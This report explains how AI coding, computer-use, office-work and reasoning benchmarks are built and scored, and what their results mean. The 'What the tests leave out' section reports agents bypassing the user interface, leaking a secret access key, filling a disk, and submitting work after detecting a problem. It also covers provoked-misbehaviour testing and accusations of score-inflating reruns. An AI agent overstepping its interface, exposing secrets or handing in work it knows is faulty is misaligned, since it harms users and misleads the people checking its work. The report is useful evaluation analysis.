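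The gap in acceptance is large and appeared in all three projects, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. METR is less sure about the trend. Acceptance rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR included only models that were the best available when released. In one project, scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

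The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts and more feedback could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The result suggests that a benchmark score isn't a reliable measure of the share of real issues a model can resolve.

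METR had already found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it knows how many passing patches a maintainer would send back. Benchmark scores do not account for the time spent reviewing and correcting such patches.

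### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, developed FrontierCode to grade models' code as a project's maintainer would. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version for projects they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the model has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

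The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainers to merge it, and the rest cover less serious problems such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Several methods of grading go beyond the tests in SWE-bench:

- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault.
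- It checks how many files and lines the patch changes, and whether it touches anything unrelated.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names and error messages in the patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail for the reason seen in the pylint task.
- A language model also assesses qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

To check the criteria, each author tries to pass them with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the valid solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post the 81% refers only to incorrect solutions that pass, compared with SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because the tasks are private. OpenAI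 could audit SWE-bench because its tasks are public, which is also how they got into the models' training data.

One example shows how strict the criteria are. A task in the jsonschema project was to create a function for printing warnings, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it throughout the code. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was the same, but the maintainer still made this a blocker because the warnings could go wrong if someone later changed the function.

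That is a good reason to ask for a revision, but arguably not to give a score of zero, since a developer could correct the patch in a minute after one comment. FrontierCode measures how often a model's first attempt meets a demanding reviewer's standards, which is narrower than whether the model can produce acceptable code.

Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from more projects, including security fixes and performance improvements, and stricter criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Cognition published these scores for both versions:

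| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

All six models scored within eight points of each other on the older version, but their scores span almost 22 points on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. A buyer relying on version 1.1 would have greatly underestimated how much the choice between these models matters on larger and more varied tasks.

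A score of 45.5% is an average, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A model could earn it by passing the blockers half the time and meeting nearly all the other criteria when it does, or by always passing the blockers with mediocre code. For the first version, Cognition also reported a separate pass rate, which is a better measure of how often a patch would be merged.

The instructions given to the model can also affect its score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each model's score is an average over five runs at the reasoning effort that gave the best result, and a run counts as zero if the model looked up the solution online. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1, it added a message telling the model to avoid unrelated changes, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the message resembles one in its Codex coding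 product and wasn't optimized for the test. However, the message describes much of what FrontierCode rewards. Even with this message, Astra scored 53.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, about the same as Claude Opus 5 (53.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (53.5%).

Code needs separate security tests because insecure code can still work. Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, had 18 models write code in four programming languages and checked it for four kinds of weakness. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that the code almost always worked but was vulnerable in 38% of cases, down from 44% in the previous round. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, produced secure code 73% of the time. Although Veracode benefits from such findings and tested for only a small sample of possible weaknesses, the gap between working code and secure code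 is too large to ignore.

### Choosing a test

No single score covers all of this, so it helps to start from the decision that the test should inform.

| Question | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model fix a described problem in an existing project? | SWE-bench Pro, with a manual check of the tasks | About 30% of the tasks are faulty, and the answers are public |
| Can it finish long technical jobs without help? | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Compare scores only within a version, and count refusals separately |
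| Would a maintainer accept its first attempt? | FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition runs it on private tasks, and the score is not a merge rate |
| Is its code secure? | A dedicated security test | Each test covers only some kinds of weakness |
| Will it work on a company's own code? | A private test built from the company's past changes | The company's own tests may be too strict or too lax |
| Does it save developers time? | An experiment with developers who work with and without it | The models may be out of date by the time the results are in |

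For most companies, a private test is worth the effort. Snowflake, a data company, built one from 65 of its own merged pull requests and describes it in *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*. The projects in SWE-bench have about 3,000 source files each, while Snowflake's main codebase has 63,000, mostly in Java and C++. The company checked that the tests for each task fail on the old code and pass with the real fix, and it ran every agent three times per task. Agents passed 80% of their attempts at changes in Java alone but only 55% when a change involved both Java and C++, a difference that a Python-only benchmark could not have measured. The best result, 62 of the 65 tasks solved at least once, came from Claude Opus 5 in Snowflake's own harness, so other companies should be careful about drawing conclusions from the ranking of the agents.

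Safety teams want to know the most a model can do, so if its code works, a maintainer's view of the code's style matters little to them. They should also read the failed attempts before taking a low score as reassurance. OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before its audit found that faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures.

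## Testing computer use and office work

Tests of office work check what the agent leaves behind, such as the records it changed, the form it submitted or the document it wrote. A grader can't check these by running them, as it can with a program. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcements include four benchmarks of this kind: OSWorld 2.0, AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam and the second version of GDPval.

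### Operating a computer: OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld consisted of desktop tasks that took a person about two minutes each. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version, which suggested that computer use was almost solved. XLANG Lab and its collaborators then built 108 longer tasks, which they describe in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

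In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds the right amounts in the receipts, checks them against emails and bank charges, and gets employee details from an earlier report. A new email may change the task while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim.

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but were too expensive to supply more than a few. As a result, most tasks resemble professional work but do not come from people who do that work.

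The agent sees screenshots of a real desktop and can use ordinary programs, including office, design and video-editing software. It can also use 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts itself, such as an email service, a bank and a team chat. Hosting them gives every run the same starting point and keeps the agent away from real accounts.

After the run, the grader checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs do most of the checking. Language models judge things that are hard to test with code, such as whether an edited image looks as requested, and their judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Two annotators also completed each task, which showed that it was solvable and how long it took them. This provides a human working time for each task, but no human success rate to compare with the models' scores.

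### Partial and all-or-nothing scoring

XLANG Lab scored each run in two ways. The first counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and the second gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, scored 20.6% by the first method and 54.8% by the second.

Suppose an expense claim has ten checkpoints of equal weight, and an agent gets everything right except for one receipt. It scores 90% with partial credit and zero with all-or-nothing scoring. Over ten such claims, the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two agents:

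| Agent | Result on ten claims | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine of ten checkpoints on every claim | 90% | 0% |
| B | Five perfect claims, no progress on the other five | 50% | 50% |

An accountant who reviews every claim anyway might prefer agent A, since correcting one field is quick. If nobody reviews the claims, agent B is better, because half of its claims are right and the other half are obviously missing.

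Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it failed to complete, based on its two scores. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to its partial score, so the other 34.2 points came from the remaining 79.4% of tasks. GPT-5.5 earned 42% on its unfinished tasks but completed only 13.0% of all tasks, so Opus 4.8's advantage was mainly in finishing tasks rather than in getting partway through them.

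In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score isn't directly comparable with XLANG Lab's 20.6% for Opus 4.8, because Astra's score includes partial credit and the 20.6% doesn't. Astra's score also covers only the offline set (the tasks that work without internet access) from an August release of the benchmark, whereas XLANG Lab used all 108 tasks in a June release. Opus 4.8's score with partial credit, 54.8%, is a closer comparison, but the task sets and releases still differ.

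A better comparison is with Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same offline set, also with partial credit. Astra leads it by 2.4 points.

Astra's partial score alone isn't enough to calculate how many tasks it completed. If it earned 43% on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, it completed about 52% of all tasks. If it earned 60% on the unfinished ones, it completed only about 32%. It's worth asking for the all-or-nothing score before leaving the model to work alone.

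### How small errors compound

All-or-nothing scores are low partly because long tasks offer many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the task needs *n* steps, the chance of completing it is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step:

| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 318 | 0.16% |

The last row uses the average number of steps Claude Opus 4.7 took per task in *OSWorld 2.0* when it made one tool call at a time. The model completed 13.9% of the tasks, far more than the 0.16% given by the formula. The formula would give 13.9% if the success rate per step were about 99.4%.

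The formula makes strong assumptions, so its result isn't a measurement of how often Opus 4.7 clicks the right button. It treats steps as independent, so a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next, and it treats every mistake as one that causes the task to fail. Real agents take many steps that can't ruin a task, such as waiting for a page to load, and they can go back and correct a wrong entry.

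Agents that repair their mistakes are much more likely to finish long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of its steps but repairs half of those mistakes in time effectively succeeds on 99% of steps, which raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 36% to 61%. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the chance is 90%. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 gained little from recovery, since they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. Some detected a problem but submitted the work anyway.

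Mistakes are also often related. In a task about purchase orders, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is working, and an agent that misses it may get many later steps wrong. When errors cluster like this, more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. But agents also forget details they gathered early on, so their error rate may rise as a task gets longer.

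Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. But the agents also did poorly on many short tasks, with an average score below 30% on 44% of those that take a person less than half an hour. One reason is that an agent may click where a moving pop-up was in its last screenshot, while a person can easily close it. Human working time, the basis of time horizons, is therefore a less reliable guide to difficulty here than in software tasks.

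### Business workflows: AutomationBench

Many office jobs involve moving information between programs. An agent can do this without a screen by using the programs' APIs, the interfaces through which they exchange data. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) bases its tasks on real workflow patterns from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. A task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat service. The agent has to find which API functions to use, follow company policies and ignore irrelevant or misleading records.

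*AssetForge* (2026), which used version 1.0.6, describes how a run works. The public set has 600 tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent can search for API functions, call them and encode data, and it can give at most 50 responses per task. A program, not a language model, then checks whether the right data ended up in the right systems. The official score counts only tasks that the agent completed in full on its first trial.

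A check of the final state can reward an agent for doing nothing. If the task is to remind only the customers who haven't paid, an idle agent meets the condition that customers who have paid get no reminder. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the benchmark gives no credit for such conditions. It scores the agent's result against the correct final state, not against a human worker's result.

In April 2026, Shepard and Salimans reported that even the best models scored below 10%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 41.4%. OpenAI published that score together with these:

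| Model | OSWorld 2.0, offline set, partial credit | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 17.4% | 48.7% |

Astra scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench but only about a tenth higher on OSWorld 2.0. The tasks are very different, but partial credit probably also contributes by hiding differences in how often the models finish them. The model with the best AutomationBench score in the table still failed nearly six out of ten workflows.

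### Professional deliverables: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval tests whether a model can produce a finished piece of professional work, such as a report or spreadsheet. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The tasks represent the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and returns the deliverable. Experts in the occupation compare it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which.

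The score is the share of comparisons with human professionals that the model wins or ties. GPT-5 Thinking scored 38.8%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If it tied in 20% of comparisons, for example, it would win 40% and score 60%.

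OpenAI also released 220 of the tasks with an automated grading service, which makes the test much cheaper to repeat. However, scores from the automated grader aren't interchangeable with scores from human experts.

The second version, GDPval v2, uses longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models it tested, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, while using 22% fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. GDPval v2 is an internal benchmark, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of these gains.

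### Long professional tasks: Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, which more than 250 industry experts helped to develop. It has over 1,000 tasks in 55 professional subfields, and OpenAI's latest comparison includes only 122 of them. The agents work on isolated Windows and Linux computers, using graphical programs and a terminal. Some graders apply fixed rules and others rely on a judge, but both compare the agent's output with hidden reference solutions, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Only 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses such software well.

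When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the many agents tested fully completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. OpenAI's leaderboard comparisons for GPT-6.2 Astra use partial credit and cover a broader set of tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% in September doesn't mean that agents had solved most of the hardest ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which would put it at about 64.5% if OpenAI used the same tasks and scoring both times. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.5 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, which would put it at about 59%. Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, but even perfect results on those nine would raise it only to about 62%, so the missing tasks could explain only part of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead.

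### What cost and time add to a score

Cost matters especially for agents that often fail, because somebody has to pay for the failed attempts and then do the work anyway. Let *p* be the model's chance of completing a task, *C* the cost of the attempt, *V* the cost of checking the result and *H* the cost of having a person do the task. If a person redoes every failed task from scratch, trying the model first saves money when

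*C* + *V* < *p* × *H*

If an office worker costs $50 an hour, a typical OSWorld 2.0 task costs $80 for a person to do. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6%, which makes *p* × *H* about $16, so using it would lose money even if checking were free. MiniMax M3, a much cheaper model, cost about $2.40 per task and completed 4.6%, which makes *p* × *H* about $3.70. It would save money only if a person could check each result in about a minute and a half. The calculation gives neither model credit for half-finished tasks, which may still save a person some work.

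Using more tokens can also have diminishing returns. For the best models on OSWorld 2.0, each additional point of full completion took roughly 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task.

At the costs OpenAI reported for Agents' Last Exam, a user could run GPT-6.2 Astra about twenty times for the price of one attempt by Fable 5.2, but the extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded.

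The choice between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is harder. Mynavi News reported that Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' general index at $4.00 per task, while Sol scored 57 at $1.01. If each point meant one more solved task in a hundred, each additional success would cost about $60. This estimate is rough because the index combines benchmarks with different scoring, but it suggests that Astra is worth its higher price when failures are expensive and that Sol is better for routine work where mistakes are easy to correct. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

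In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. A user waiting for the result may care more about that 35-minute difference than about the 6.9 points between their scores, though the extra time hardly matters for work that runs overnight.

### What the tests leave out

Real requests are often vague, and part of a professional's job is to find out what the client wants. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as performing at expert level on "well-specified tasks", where that work is already done. Only six of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are tagged as requiring the agent to ask the user something. When financial evidence was missing from a visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for it.

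Current models still tend to guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. This rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, not how many of its statements are wrong overall. In office work, a confident guess about an account number may be worse than no answer.

Interruptions are also rare in these tests. Ten of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks change while the agent is working, usually through a new email or chat message. An ordinary working day has many more interruptions, including ones unrelated to the task.

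The scores also barely reflect how much damage a mistake does. On AutomationBench, a workflow with one wrong entry fails just like one in which the agent sends a confidential file to every customer. XLANG Lab checked some tasks for harmful side effects but reported these separately. One agent published a code project and leaked a secret access key with it. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when only 398 MB was free. In about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the user interface, for example by extracting data directly from the application.

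OpenAI tests for such mistakes internally, using tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates can't predict how often accidents happen in ordinary work, but a company that plans to give an agent access to its accounts needs this kind of test as well as a completion score.

### Comparison with paid work

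*Agents' Last Exam* starts from the observation that higher benchmark scores have not led to economically meaningful use in many professions. One way to investigate this gap is to give agents work that somebody has already paid for, as Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did with freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

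That result came out in October 2025, the same month that Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching experts on GDPval. The findings can both be true because the freelance projects were larger and included work such as animation, 3D design and architecture, in which agents often produced incomplete or unusable files.

The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and predates every model in the table of September scores, so it isn't a good estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. The freelancers had also already agreed the details with their clients, so the agents didn't have to. A company can get more relevant evidence by giving a current agent some projects the company has already completed and counting how many of the results it would have paid for.

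## Testing general reasoning

An agent that fails to file an expense claim may have reasoned badly or clicked in the wrong place. Reasoning tests involve little software, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from bad reasoning. But developers use "reasoning" for at least three abilities: answering questions in a specialist field, solving research-level mathematics problems, and working out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle.

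| Test | Human comparison | Best score at or near launch | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | About 70% for experts with doctorates | 39% | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | None for the whole exam | Under 10% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | Hours or days of a researcher's work per problem | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems) |
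| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% for two testers | About 20%, in 2020 | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved each task | Under 5% | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two of ten people solved each game | 0.5% | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

### Expert questions

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer with a search engine. The researchers selected the 198 from a larger set by keeping questions that other experts in the field got right and a majority of skilled people from other fields got wrong, even with unlimited web access. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

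The questions are public. The researchers asked people not to repost them as plain text and added a marker string so that developers can filter them out of training data, but these protections only work if everyone cooperates. The test also leaves little room for higher scores. In September 2026, OpenAI listed six models with scores from 92.6% to 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic fields, most of which require a short exact answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from experts and accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low. The organizers published most of the questions but kept a private set. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can show whether it does better on questions it may have seen.

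The best model in OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.0% with tools, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. These scores may understate the models' ability. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) describes each problem in Tier 4, the most difficult part, as the product of a several-week project by a professor or postdoctoral researcher. The answer to each FrontierMath problem is a number or another exact object that a program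 can check, so a model can get credit without a valid proof.

Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro instead did better on the withheld problems, solving ten of the 20 and five of the 28, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but this result gives no sign of an unfair advantage.

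Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web during the test because the problems are not public and looking up mathematics papers is allowed. The same post shows how much results on a small test can vary. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs but solved partly different problems each time, for a combined total of eight, or 17%.

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September, equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The rise took 14 months, but the problems changed during that time.

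### What the FrontierMath corrections mean for older scores

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes mistakes that Epoch found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade existing answers, but the other was in the problem statement, so it had to rerun the stronger models. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Digital Applied reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

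When a reference answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong, so the old scores were generally too low. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The old scores are therefore still fairly reliable for comparing two models, but not for judging how much mathematics either could do.

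Faulty problems could have lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score from as much as 52% to 31%. The model solved 15 of 48 problems, and up to 19 of its 33 failures could have been on faulty ones, which would leave 15 solved out of 29 sound problems. By the same calculation, the launch score of about 5%, or two or three problems, would have been at most 10%. These are rough estimates, since they assume that the faulty problems were about as hard as the others. They suggest that the correction accounts for only a small part of the rise to 97.6%. Epoch has also rescored some notable older models on the new version, and those scores are a better basis for a trend.

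### Learning the rules of a puzzle

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, whereas expert questions and mathematics problems reward knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, and then apply it to a new grid.

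ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but combines several rules in one task. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't published. The foundation tests companies' models on a "semi-private" set through an online interface, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps a separate set for its competitions.

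These precautions did not fully protect the first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC color code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) while solving a task, although the prompt did not mention ARC or the code. The foundation believes that frontier models have seen many similar tasks. A developer can have a model invent millions of tasks in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. A high score may then reflect practice more than an ability to learn quickly.

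ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. Only 25 are public, and the foundation designed the other 110 to be harder than the public games and different from them.

### Playing and scoring an ARC-AGI-3 game

One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells and a short prompt to win the game. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

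The model first has to find out what it controls, for example by pressing a key and seeing what moves. It can then test where the walls are and look for something that ends the level. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the model has learned with new rules. The game changes only when the model acts, so it can take any amount of time to think, but every experiment uses up an action.

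ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played the game tu93 in a setup that let it write and run code. Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened. The people who tested the games had no such tools, so this run shows what the model and its programs can do together.

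The score compares the number of actions the model used on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

Level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. At 100 actions the formula would give 1%, but the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number. A level can earn slightly more than 100% if the model beats the baseline, although no game can. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An invented example shows the effect:

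| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The model completed four of the game's five levels but scored about 34% for the game, so an ARC-AGI-3 score is not the share of games or levels a model can solve.

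At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April edition of the foundation's paper uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level. This baseline is easier to match, and it excludes people who gave up. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and an average person would score less than 100%.

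Thinking and the computing power it takes don't count as actions. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Researchers also disagree about what made the games hard for earlier models. The foundation argues that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a strategy tailored to games of that kind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the results depend on perception rather than planning. If the paper is right, early models trailed people partly because they had difficulty seeing shapes in a grid of numbers.

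### How quickly the tests saturate

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years as a useful test of frontier models. Models reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2 within 18 months. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the foundation had confirmed GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100%.

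The jump was hard to predict from the scores in the months before that. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto noted that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% three months later. He extrapolated that models would saturate the test by the end of the year, which turned out to be slightly cautious. ARC Prize offers a partial explanation for the jump. It had expected models to need many more actions than people to solve games, but found that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the rules. A model that almost understands a game may therefore score close to zero, and a modest improvement can then raise its score sharply.

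### The dispute over general intelligence

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim the company has reached AGI.

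The case for Brockman's view rests on Astra's breadth. The model leads or nearly leads in mathematics, unfamiliar games, coding and computer use, and nobody built it for only one of them. It has also helped produce new results, which memorized test answers can't explain. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower that bound to 186.

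ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and closed, their rules never vary by chance, and each has a definite goal, unlike most real-world problems. The foundation had also said at the benchmark's launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It does expect a future AGI to solve the games with the foundation's standard harness, but Astra fell well short of that.

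Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. On this view, a high score on a fixed type of test shows that the training data covers that type. The ARC-AGI-3 paper partly supports this, saying that current reasoning models can automate work where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on such knowledge. Astra's results on private games are evidence against the simplest version of Marcus's argument, since the model could not have memorized those games. But developers had five months to train on games of the same kind. OpenAI says its harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, though that doesn't establish what was in the training data.

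In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accuse developers of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions until the score peaks. A draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results suggest the figures differ because 98.6% is the score at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% is the score at a lower one. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort. Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score, but only by 1.3 points here.

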